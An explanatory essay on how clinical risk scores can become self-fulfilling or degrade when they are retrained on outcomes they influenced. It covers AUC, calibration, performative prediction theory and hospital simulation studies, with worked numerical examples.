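The general result covers a simple setting. Each patient has or lacks one characteristic X, such as a fast-growing tumour, and either has the outcome (Y = 1) or does not. Before the score is introduced, doctors ignore X and treat everybody or nobody. Once it is in use, they follow a threshold policy whose cut-off falls between the scores of patients with X and those without, so treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

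The outcome Y can be good or bad. If Y = 1 means survival, the policy treats people with a good prognosis, as at the cancer centre. If Y = 1 means a heart attack, it treats people at high risk, as with statins.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score, together with its cut-off, self-fulfilling if

AUC after the change ≥ AUC before the change.

They call it harmful for a group if that group does worse under the new policy than under the old one. When Y = 1 is the good outcome, this means

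P(Y = 1 | X = x) after the change < P(Y = 1 | X = x) before the change,

and when Y = 1 is the bad outcome, the inequality is reversed.

This use of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the usual one. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term in the 1940s, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) follows him in defining a self-fulfilling prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be correct. The radiotherapy score doesn't fit that definition, because it predicts that 50% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 30% do. The new policy leaves the score's ranking correct but makes one of its two survival predictions wrong.

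A prognosis can also be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, imagines a coma patient, Chris, whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of that prediction and Chris dies, so the prediction comes true whether or not Chris could have recovered. If doctors did this for 100 such patients, of whom 20 would have recovered with continued treatment, all 100 would die, and the record would show 100 correct predictions and no sign that 20 of the patients could have recovered.

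As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But if doctors nearly always withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis, few patients with that prognosis will have outcomes that withdrawal didn't influence. Those few may also be unusual, since someone had a reason to keep treating them.

### Why the AUC rises

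A score is guaranteed to be self-fulfilling if the treatment does not make Y = 1 less likely in either group (Proposition 5 in the paper). This follows from the two shares that make up the AUC.

Suppose a new policy treats only the group with the higher score, and the treatment makes the outcome (Y = 1) more likely in both groups. If doctors used to treat everyone, the lower-scoring group loses the treatment and fewer of its members have the outcome. That group then makes up a smaller share of the people with the outcome and a larger share of those without it, and both changes raise the AUC. If doctors used to treat nobody, the higher-scoring group gains the treatment and more of its members have the outcome. That group then makes up a larger share of the people with the outcome and a smaller share of those without it, which also raises the AUC. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely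 in both groups, these changes reverse and the AUC falls.

The same relation can be written as one formula. Let q be the share of patients in the higher-scored group, a and b the frequencies of the outcome in the higher- and lower-scored groups, and P the frequency among all patients. Then

AUC = ½ + q(1 − q)(a − b) / (2P(1 − P)).

At the cancer centre, a − b doubles from 20 to 40 points while P(1 − P) hardly changes, so the difference between the AUC and 0.5, the value expected by chance, also nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.20.

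The same reasoning applies however well or badly the score ranked patients to begin with, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out. Suppose the centre randomly labelled its patients with fast tumours "good prognosis" or "poor prognosis" and gave radiotherapy only to those with a good label. Survival would be 50% in the group with a good label and 30% in the other. The random labels would then have an AUC of 0.60, the same as the tumour score had before the centre started using it.

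When a high score predicts a bad outcome, a treatment that helps high-scoring patients lowers the AUC. Statins, for example, reduce the risk of the patients whom the score ranks highest, which brings their risk closer to everyone else's. A score of this kind can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the treatment makes the outcome worse for at least one group. That can happen with a drug that passed its trials, because trials usually establish only that a drug helps on average, but it should be less common.

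### When the new policy does harm

By Proposition 7, the new policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that helped them or gives them one that makes them worse off. Because the other group's treatment stays the same, this harm also worsens the average outcome across both groups.

A hospital might test a risk score on past records from ten other hospitals and find excellent discrimination and calibration in all of them, yet a treatment policy based on the score could still harm patients. These tests check only how well the score predicts risk under current care, whereas harm depends on the effect of the treatment that the policy adds or takes away.

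"Harmful" here means worse than past care, a demanding standard when a treatment becomes scarce. Suppose a different treatment raises survival from 40% to 70% for patients with slow tumours and from 40% to 50% for those with fast ones, but the centre now has only half as much of it. If a score reserves the treatment for slow tumours, average survival falls from 60% to 55% and the AUC rises, so the score counts as harmful and self-fulfilling. Yet this is the best use of the remaining supply, since a lottery would give 50% survival and treating only fast tumours would give 45%. Under scarcity, a hospital should compare the score with other ways of sharing out the same supply, a comparison the radiotherapy score also fails.

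### Working back from the AUC to the harm

Because only one group's treatment changes, three facts are enough to work out whether the change did harm: whether the outcome is good or bad, whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. The past policy determines which group's treatment changed, and the change in AUC shows which way that group's outcomes moved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list all eight combinations. The fourth column here adds the reasoning.

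| A high score predicts | Doctors used to treat | AUC afterwards | What must have happened | The change was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a good outcome | everyone | higher | Low scorers lost the treatment and did worse | harmful |
| a good outcome | everyone | lower | Low scorers lost the treatment and did better | beneficial |
| a good outcome | no one | higher | High scorers gained the treatment and did better | beneficial |
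| a good outcome | no one | lower | High scorers gained the treatment and did worse | harmful |
| a bad outcome | everyone | higher | Low scorers lost the treatment and did better | beneficial |
| a bad outcome | everyone | lower | Low scorers lost the treatment and did worse | harmful |
| a bad outcome | no one | higher | High scorers gained the treatment and did worse | harmful |
| a bad outcome | no one | lower | High scorers gained the treatment and did better | beneficial |

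Harm occurs in two of the four cases with a higher AUC and in two of the four with a lower AUC. The AUC therefore can't be used to tell whether a score causes harm without the other two facts.

Adopting a score can help or harm patients with the same change in AUC, depending on who was treated before. In two hypothetical clinics, half the patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment and half have an 8% risk, and a statin cuts anyone's risk by a quarter. One clinic has been treating nobody and the other has been treating everyone. Both then adopt a score and give statins only to the high-risk half, which leaves that half with a 15% risk and the other half with an 8% risk. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.59 in both clinics, but the average risk falls from 14% to 11.5% in the clinic that treated nobody and rises from 10.5% to 11.5% in the one that treated everyone.

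The table is of limited use in practice. If a treatment is known to help both groups, adding it is beneficial and withdrawing it is harmful, regardless of the AUC. The AUC adds information only when it is unclear whether the treatment helps the group whose care changed. Even then, anyone who can calculate an AUC has the patients' scores and outcomes, and can compare each group's outcomes before and after the change. At the cancer centre, a fall in survival from 50% to 30% among patients with fast tumours is a much clearer warning than a rise in the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70.

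Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing a score that a hospital adopted without a proper evaluation, when the AUC may be almost the only reported result. They don't recommend it for evaluating new scores.

### What calibration reveals

Calibration is less likely than the AUC to make a harmful score look accurate. By Theorem 10, a score that was calibrated on the old records stays calibrated under the new policy only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect.

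The proof takes one line. A group's outcome can change only through its treatment, so

change in P(Y = 1 | x) = (change in the share of the group treated) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

If the score was right about the group before and is still right now, the left side is zero, so one of the two factors on the right must also be zero. A score that passes both checks has therefore made no change that affects the outcome. This is a problem for hospitals that treat lasting calibration as a sign of success, because a score that improved outcomes would have failed the second check.

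At the cancer centre, the score still correctly predicts 70% for slow tumours, because those patients' treatment did not change. For fast tumours, it predicts 50%, but the centre observes 30%. Checking calibration therefore reveals the change, which looked like an improvement when measured by AUC.

But a score can also become miscalibrated because patients do better. Suppose 50% of patients with fast tumours survived with radiotherapy, but 70% would survive without it because the treatment was shortening their lives. If doctors withdrew it, the score would still predict 50% survival and would again be wrong by 20 points for that group. Many summaries of calibration record only the size of such errors, so they don't show whether 20 more patients in every 100 died or survived.

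The direction of the error is more informative, because survival below the prediction means that patients are doing worse than expected from the old records. But the centre can attribute this to the new policy only if it knows that the score was calibrated for these patients beforehand and that nothing else changed, such as how ill they were on arrival. Someone who doesn't suspect the policy will probably conclude that the score was too optimistic about fast-growing tumours.

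Checking calibration only after the change does not protect patients. A score that predicted 70% for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones would lead the centre to the same policy and be perfectly calibrated under it, yet 20 more patients would die. Theorem 10 doesn't rule this out, because the score's predictions would not have matched the old records.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that no matter how predictions influence outcomes, it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that are calibrated, to any desired precision, on the outcomes they help bring about. Economists had argued since the 1920s about whether this was possible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

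Perdomo also shows that the resulting predictions can be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, forecasting an event with probability p makes it happen with a probability one percentage point higher if p is at most 50%, and one percentage point lower if p is above 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, while providing no more information than a coin toss. A forecast of 0% would be far more accurate, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

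The same example shows that even a highly accurate forecast can lead to bad outcomes. A forecast of 100% would make the event happen 99% of the time, and a forecast of 0% would make it happen 1% of the time, so each would be wrong only 1% of the time. If the event is a patient's death, the two forecasts are equally accurate but lead to death rates of 99% and 1%.

### How large the effect can be

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether harmful self-fulfilling scores require unusual conditions. They calculated the outcomes and AUCs for a grid of 4,840 combinations of assumptions, leaving out those in which the characteristic X did not affect the outcome. X multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.1 to 2.5. The treatment multiplied them by 1/2.5 to 2.5, and its effect could differ between the two groups.

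Harmful self-fulfilling scores appeared in many parts of the grid. They occurred both when the treatment had about the same effect on everyone's odds and when it helped one group and hurt the other. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. This remained true when the researchers kept only treatments that help on average, as approved treatments normally do.

In one combination from the grid, the groups are equal in size, X multiplies the odds of a good outcome by only 1.1, and the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 2.5. While doctors treat everyone, 60% of the lower-scored group and 63% of the higher-scored group do well, and the score barely predicts outcomes, with an AUC of 0.51. Once doctors treat only the higher-scored group, 63% of that group still do well, but the share in the lower-scored group falls to 38%. The AUC rises to 0.62, and nearly all of that apparent skill comes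 from withholding treatment from the lower-scored group. The share of all patients who do well falls from 61% to 50%.

Most of the treatment effects in van Amsterdam and colleagues' grid are reasonable, as they say, but an odds ratio of 2.5 is large. In this combination, it is the difference between 38% and 60% of patients doing well. With an odds ratio of 1.45, the AUC rises only from 0.51 to 0.56. As a rough rule, when the groups are equal in size and about half of all patients have the outcome, a rise of 0.1 in the AUC requires one group's outcome rate to change by about 20 percentage points.

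Smaller harms are probably more common, and they are easier to miss. With the odds ratio of 1.45, nine in every hundred lower-scored patients lose a good outcome, while the AUC rises by 0.05. In a hospital with a few hundred patients, that rise could easily be due to chance, and anyone who thought it was real would probably see it as an improvement.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem covers one yes-or-no characteristic, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a score that nobody retrains. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave other cases to future work. Examples in which their conclusions no longer hold are easy to find.

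Most real records contain a mixture of treated and untreated patients. Suppose doctors at two centres had been treating a random half of each group, until a score led both centres to treat every patient with a slow tumour and none with a fast one. At one centre, the treatment works as in the original example. At the other, it raises survival from 50% to 70% for patients with slow tumours and from 30% to 40% for those with fast ones.

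| | Average survival before | Average survival after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps only fast tumours | 55% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Treatment helps slow tumours more | 47.5% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The AUC rises to the same value at both centres, but average survival falls at one and rises at the other. Knowing the past policy and the change in AUC is no longer enough to tell at which centre average survival improved. Harm to a group also no longer implies a worse average. At the centre where average survival rose, survival among patients with fast tumours fell from 35% to 30%.

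Calibration is also less reassuring when patients differ in ways the score ignores. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient with fast tumours. Radiotherapy raises survival from 40% to 60% for one type and lowers it from 60% to 40% for the other, so average survival in the group is 50% with or without treatment. If a centre withdraws radiotherapy from this group, the score's calibration and AUC don't change, but survival falls by 20 percentage points for half of these patients. Theorem 10 still holds for the group as a whole, because the average effect is zero, but it doesn't rule out harm to types of patient that the score fails to distinguish.

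A more basic limit is that all the evidence is mathematical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data and don't document a real score that did harm in this way. They claim that the usual evaluation would neither prevent such harm nor reveal it.

### Replies and extensions

The published reactions mostly accept the result but differ over how much it affects current practice. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* collected several when the paper appeared in April 2025. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, gives an example outside cancer. A hospital predicts which patients will recover poorly after a knee replacement so that it can offer them intensive rehabilitation. Because rehabilitation is expensive and in short supply, the hospital instead reserves it for the patients with the best predicted recovery.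 The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted. Under the original plan, the same score would have given them intensive rehabilitation, so the problem lies in the policy as much as in the prediction.

Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said the British health service did not yet use such models widely. In his view, its decision-support systems are more often used with equipment such as MRI scanners, to help with diagnosis or speed up image processing. He thought the problem was less serious for diagnosis.

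A model's prediction from an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia, but a prediction of death within six months can lead to a decision that makes it true. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of an older model to estimate how a new one would affect patients. The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and it is restricted to settings in which predictions don't influence the true answer. The assumption can fail even there, for instance if doctors act contrary to the predictions, so the paper gives a way to check it against trial data. It would be badly wrong for a patient with a fast-growing tumour, since a prediction of death might be correct only because the centre withheld radiotherapy.

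In intensive care, by contrast, doctors often decide whether to start or continue a treatment based on a prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which van Amsterdam co-wrote, applies the argument to ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the patient's blood. In the paper's hypothetical case, a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, doesn't get ECMO, and dies.

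Balcarcel and colleagues do not argue that the hospital should ignore the prognosis. For a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, a high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile. For the stem-cell patient, ECMO might help despite the high risk. Both patients can have the same score, so a single cut-off treats them alike. The cut-off also stays the same when ECMO technology improves, and because the hospital no longer gives ECMO to the patients it excludes, it has no results of its own to show that they would now do better.

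All these arguments assume that predictions change outcomes in the setting where the score is used. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing this before deployment by assigning predictions at random and comparing outcomes. At the cancer centre, 60% of patients randomly labelled "good prognosis" would survive, because they would all get radiotherapy, compared with 50% of those labelled "poor prognosis". By the paper's formula, detecting that difference takes at least 190 patients with each label, and even then the test would detect it only about half the time. If the difference were 1 percentage point instead of 10, the minimum would be about 18,500 patients with each label. A company can randomise product recommendations on that scale, but a cancer centre would have to give thousands of dying patients a made-up prognosis and treat them accordingly.

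## What happens when a score is retrained on outcomes it has changed?

Most scores eventually need updating because patients, treatments and statistical methods change. Developers usually retrain them, which means fitting the formula again to newer records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues assumed no retraining when they studied harmful self-fulfilling scores. When a score is retrained, the newer records include the effects of treatments given in response to the old score, so the new score can lead doctors to withhold a treatment from the people it was helping.

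### A score that works, until someone updates it

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment and the other half have a 10% risk. The clinic has never treated anyone, so a score fitted to its records correctly predicts 40% and 10%, with an AUC of 0.70. The clinic then starts treating everyone whose predicted risk is 25% or more. Treatment cuts the high-risk half's risk to 20%, which lowers the average risk across all patients from 25% to 15%.

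The score now looks worse. Its AUC drops to 0.60 because the two halves have more similar outcomes, and it predicts a 40% risk for the high-risk half, of whom only 20% now have heart attacks. The clinic decides the score is out of date and retrains it. The new score predicts 20% for the high-risk half and 10% for the other half, which matches the latest records exactly. But 20% is below the cut-off, so the clinic stops treating the high-risk half, and their risk returns to 40%.

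| Period | Predicted risk, high-risk half | Treated? | Heart attacks, high-risk half | Heart attacks, everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | none | no | 40% | 25% | none |
| Original score | 40% | yes | 20% | 15% | 0.60 |
| After one retraining | 20% | no | 40% | 25% | 0.70 |
| After two retrainings | 40% | yes | 20% | 15% | 0.60 |

If the clinic keeps retraining, it will treat these patients in every other period. Anyone who judged the updates by AUC would think the first repaired the score and the second damaged it.

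Patients can lose treatment this way only if their risk is above the cut-off without treatment and below it with treatment. If the cut-off is 10% and everyone above it takes a statin that removes a quarter of the risk, these are people with an untreated risk between 10% and about 13%. Someone with an untreated risk of 30% would still score 22.5% after retraining. If the drug halved the risk, the range would extend to 20%, so more people could lose treatment when the drug is more effective.

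### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explained in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that, in general, the better a score and the treatment that follows it work, the faster the score appears to degrade. They warned that refitting the score may not be the best response, and recommended modelling the outcome and the treatment together.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, replied that including treatments in the model is not enough. For example, the PREDICT score gave a 75-year-old woman a higher risk with blood-pressure drugs than without them. Estimating untreated risk requires causal methods, and without them a score can class high-risk patients as low-risk, as happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Updating a successful score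 makes this worse, because more patients in the newer records were treated successfully.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses vaccination as a simple example. A population gets vaccinated because its risk of influenza is high. Later records show little influenza, and someone who looks only at those records might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

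Their second example shows that retraining can also distort how much risk a score attributes to a single input. Suppose a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, and a score reflects this. Doctors respond by taking patients off the drug. If the records list only the drugs each patient was taking on the day of the prediction, patients who then stopped the drug and stayed out of hospital are still recorded as taking it. A score retrained on these records will understate the drug's danger.

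Balcarcel and colleagues call this pattern a negative feedback loop, because the response to a prediction makes it less likely to come true. In their intensive-care example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the prediction counts as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors act on the model's predictions. If they nearly always do, and fewer patients deteriorate than the model predicted, the apparent false alarms may be cases where treatment prevented the deterioration.

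### When repeated updates settle down

Not every clinic would swing back and forth like the one in the table, and Liley and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a fixed prediction. They call it naive updating when a developer fits each new score to the latest records and replaces the old score without accounting for its effect on those records.

A simplified version of their model needs three quantities: a group's untreated risk p, the benefit B of treatment, and the share s(R) of the group that doctors treat when the score is R. If each new score perfectly predicts the outcomes under the previous one, then

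next score = p − s(R) · B.

A higher score leads to more treatment and therefore to a lower score after retraining. If the share treated changes smoothly with the score, as Liley and colleagues assume, retraining leaves exactly one score unchanged. If a 1-point rise in the score near that value lowers the next score by 1 point or more, repeated retraining ends up alternating between two scores. If the drop is smaller, the scores converge on that value, landing alternately above and below it.

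Suppose that doctors in the clinic treat a share of patients equal to twice the predicted risk, instead of using a cut-off. At a score of 40% they treat 80% of the high-risk half, and at 20% they treat 40%. Treatment still lowers risk by 20 points, so successive scores are 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and they eventually settle at about 28.6%. Each 1-point rise in the score leads doctors to treat another 2% of the group, which lowers the next score by 0.4 points. The scores would not settle if doctors treated at least another 5% of the group for each extra point. A sharp cut-off is the extreme case because a tiny change in the score can start or stop treatment for the whole group.

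The score of 28.6% is perfectly calibrated, but doctors who follow it treat only 57% of the high-risk half. If they apply the same rule to the low-risk half, and treatment halves that group's risk too, the low-risk score settles at 9.1% and 18% of those patients get treatment. Among 1,000 patients, this results in about 377 treatments and 188 heart attacks. Giving all 377 treatments to high-risk patients would result in about 175 heart attacks. Liley and colleagues use their own counterexample to prove that naive updating, even when it converges, doesn't generally prevent as many bad outcomes as the available treatment could.

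They also show that a better-fitting method can produce a score that performs worse once people act on it. An institution that compares scores by their observed performance might therefore reject a real improvement.

Alternatively, doctors can keep the old score and treat people according to it first, then use the new score to find who is still at risk and treat them further. Each score keeps its meaning because doctors use it in the same situation in which its developers fitted it. Under some conditions, this brings everyone to nearly the same level of risk. But Liley and colleagues note that the cost could be arbitrarily large, and in some of their simulations the scores changed chaotically and never settled.

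Naive updating is harmless when nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues give the example of a heart-surgery score that doctors use to tell patients what to expect, but not to recommend for or against an operation.

### Stable and optimal predictions

A more general theory covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, including credit scores and traffic forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, represent a model by its parameters θ, such as the weights in a risk score. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution uses that model. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by squaring the error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the outcomes that it helps to bring about:

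PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

"Risk" here means prediction error, not danger to a patient. A model's performative risk is its error on the outcomes that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the outcomes that the stable model produced, so retraining on those outcomes returns the same model.

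The clinic with the 25% cut-off has no stable score. Any prediction of 25% or more for the high-risk half leads to a risk of 20%, and any lower prediction leads to a risk of 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a starker example, in which retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model. It uses three numbers:

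- ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best parameters.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.4, each round removes at least 60% of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions fails, there are cases in which retraining never converges. In the two-group clinic, no finite ε exists because an arbitrarily small change around 25% decides whether half the patients get treatment.

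Stable and optimal models can differ even in simple cases. Suppose a group's chance of an event is 60% plus one fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%. It makes the event happen about 77% of the time, so it is too high, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because the event has become more predictable. This example adds numbers to a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, who also prove that the parameters of stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When predictions have little influence on outcomes, a stable model is therefore nearly as accurate as an optimal one.

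Neither a performatively stable prediction nor a performatively optimal one is necessarily good for patients. Suppose half of a group of patients with lung failure would survive on an ECMO machine and none without it. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A prediction of 50% is stable, because the patients get ECMO and half survive. A prediction of 0% is also stable, because they don't get ECMO and all die. The performatively optimal prediction is 0%, because it is never wrong.

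A score that would serve the heart clinic's patients is neither accurate nor optimal in this sense. If it always predicted the high-risk half's untreated risk of 40%, the clinic would always treat them, and only 20% would have heart attacks. The score's average squared error for that half would be 0.20, compared with 0.1625 for a prediction of 25%, which is just high enough to trigger treatment. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes the general point that a model that predicts what would happen if nobody used it does not minimise performative risk. Such a model can still be stable if each retraining corrects for its influence on the records. The paper also notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares deployed models only with each other, and not with having no model, so it can't measure whether introducing one helped anybody.

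### False alarms that come true

Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome or cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. A model that predicts readmission prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission, while a model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life support, which causes the death.

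Retraining makes this second kind of loop, a positive feedback loop, harder to escape. In the hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, below the 10% cut-off, so the hospital refuses them ECMO. After developers retrain the model on the resulting deaths, it predicts a 0% chance. A modest improvement in ECMO might have raised the original prediction above the cut-off, but the new prediction is much further below it.

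Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of retraining using 31,269 records of intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained models to predict death and assumed that doctors who trusted a prediction of death would give only palliative care. When a model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's record from survival to death. They then retrained the model on the changed records.

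One experiment used a logistic regression model with a cut-off set to give a 20% false positive rate, meaning that the model wrongly predicts death for a fifth of the people who would survive. After each update, the researchers reset the cut-off to keep the rate at 20% in the available records. On separate records that the loop had not altered, the false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC barely changed.

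The AUC stayed the same because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order. The false positive rate rose because the altered records made earlier mistakes look correct. Suppose the first model wrongly predicts death for 180 of 900 people who would survive. Once their records show deaths, those predictions count as correct, and the cut-off can fall until the model also wrongly predicts death for a fifth of the other 720. In practice, the older records slow this down because they contain no such errors. The false positive rate rose least when updates used all the data so far and most when they used only the newest data. But earlier research on records from the same hospital had recommended refitting on only the past year's data, because such a model adapts fastest to other changes.

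Adam and colleagues also used two decades of records to compare a model they updated every year with one they trained only on the first two years. The updated model did clearly better without feedback but worse with it. A hospital that can't tell whether feedback is present therefore doesn't know whether updating will help.

The simulation is deliberately severe. When the simulated doctors trust the score fully, deaths nearly triple in the first round alone, from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients, which any hospital would notice. Adam and colleagues found that the feedback loop was much weaker when the doctors were more sceptical. The experiment shows how errors can reinforce themselves and why the AUC can miss them, but it does not estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

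### How little use it takes

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, criticised earlier simulations for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. They focused on models that help, using data on 130,000 patients from the Boston hospital and Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York.

In their first scenario, a model predicts death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and simulated its use in the next. To represent successful treatment, they changed the outcome to survival for a share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. Each time, they set the cut-off so that the model flagged 90% of deaths.

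Preventing even 5% of the correctly predicted deaths damaged the retrained model. After one retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that nobody had used. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560.

Some of these false alarms may be patients whom the model saved, since the records can't distinguish them from patients who were never in danger. The researchers also simulated harm from neglect by changing the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. If about 10% of patients die, this adds roughly 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, about as many as the model prevents. These 4 patients look healthy, so a model will probably miss them. Since it is allowed to miss only about 10 deaths in total, the cut-off has to fall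 a long way to catch enough of the other deaths.

The results fit this explanation. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when the model was not used, 0.48 when treatment prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and 0.41 when it prevented 50%. Specificity fell more in the first step, when the neglect presumably also began, than in the tenfold increase in successful treatment that followed. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even without neglect. That is plausible, but those few added deaths may account for much of the drop at low levels of use.

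In a second scenario, one model can damage the data used to train another. Of 1,074 deaths in the Mount Sinai training records, 404 followed an acute kidney injury within 72 hours. If a model helps doctors prevent kidney injuries, it will also help them prevent some of these deaths, which changes the records used to train a later mortality model. In the scenario, preventing half of the injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted removed 185 deaths from the records. The new mortality model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

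Two models in use at once can also interfere with each other. If doctors act on a warning about a patient's kidneys, the patient's condition changes, and a prediction of death made an hour earlier no longer applies. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, doctors acted on 75% of the correct warnings, which made about 5,800 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 7,000 of 23,053 mortality predictions invalid. They recommend issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's care.

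According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, the published version of the study found that specificity in the first scenario fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The drop from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of that range.

Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs. One added an input marking the patients whose predictions doctors had acted on, and the other dropped those patients from the data. Neither fully restored the model's performance. Models with the added input tended to rely on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Both repairs also require records of which predictions doctors acted on, and Vaid and colleagues report that hospitals often deploy models without keeping any.

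### What newer theory adds

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem applies only when a model has limited influence on outcomes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the influence is strong. The key assumption is that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest case, the average outcome for a person is S + b · f, where S is this stable part, f is the model's current prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. If the developer adds a penalty of size d for large predictions, the next prediction is

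(S + b · f) / (1 + d),

and retraining converges whenever b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining settle, however strong the feedback is.

The clinic whose doctors treat twice the predicted share of patients fits this formula. For the high-risk half, S is the untreated risk of 40% and b is −0.4. Retraining already converges there without a penalty, and adding one would do harm. With d = 0.4, the score would settle at 22% instead of 28.6%. Doctors would then treat 44% of the group instead of 57%, and 31% would have heart attacks instead of 28.6%. The penalty stabilizes predictions by shrinking them, which is a problem when doctors use the size of the predictions to decide whom to treat.

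Another of Hardt's results, which could be more useful to a clinic, is that three successive models are enough to work out both b and S. From scores of 24%, 30.4% and 27.84%, b is the second change divided by the first, −2.56 / 6.4, or −0.4. The stable part, S, is then 30.4 + 0.4 × 24, or 40%, which is the untreated risk that could not be seen in the later records. This works only if the outcome responds to the prediction in a straight line and nothing else changes between updates. The clinic with the cut-off does not meet the first condition, and the same calculation on its scores of 20%, 40% and 20% gives an untreated risk of 60%. Hardt also shows that the calculation fails if the feedback or the stable part changes over time, as both would when a hospital adopts a better drug.

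*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a different limit, on how well results from a sample carry over to a whole population. In its example, a German employment agency tries a score in Bavaria, gives training places to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, and wants to know how well the score would work in the whole country. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the score predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the trial is misleadingly encouraging. The paper proves upper limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. These limits guarantee less as the agency sends more people to training because of the score, though actual errors may be much smaller than the limits allow. But retraining on a sample that the score has already changed can improve the guarantee.

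None of this is standard procedure in hospitals yet. Balcarcel and colleagues report little evidence or guidance on how to keep updating a model safely. TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment that follows a prediction might affect the model's later performance. Liley and colleagues suggest never computing the score for a randomly chosen group, so that the score doesn't affect their records, though those people also lose any benefit from it.

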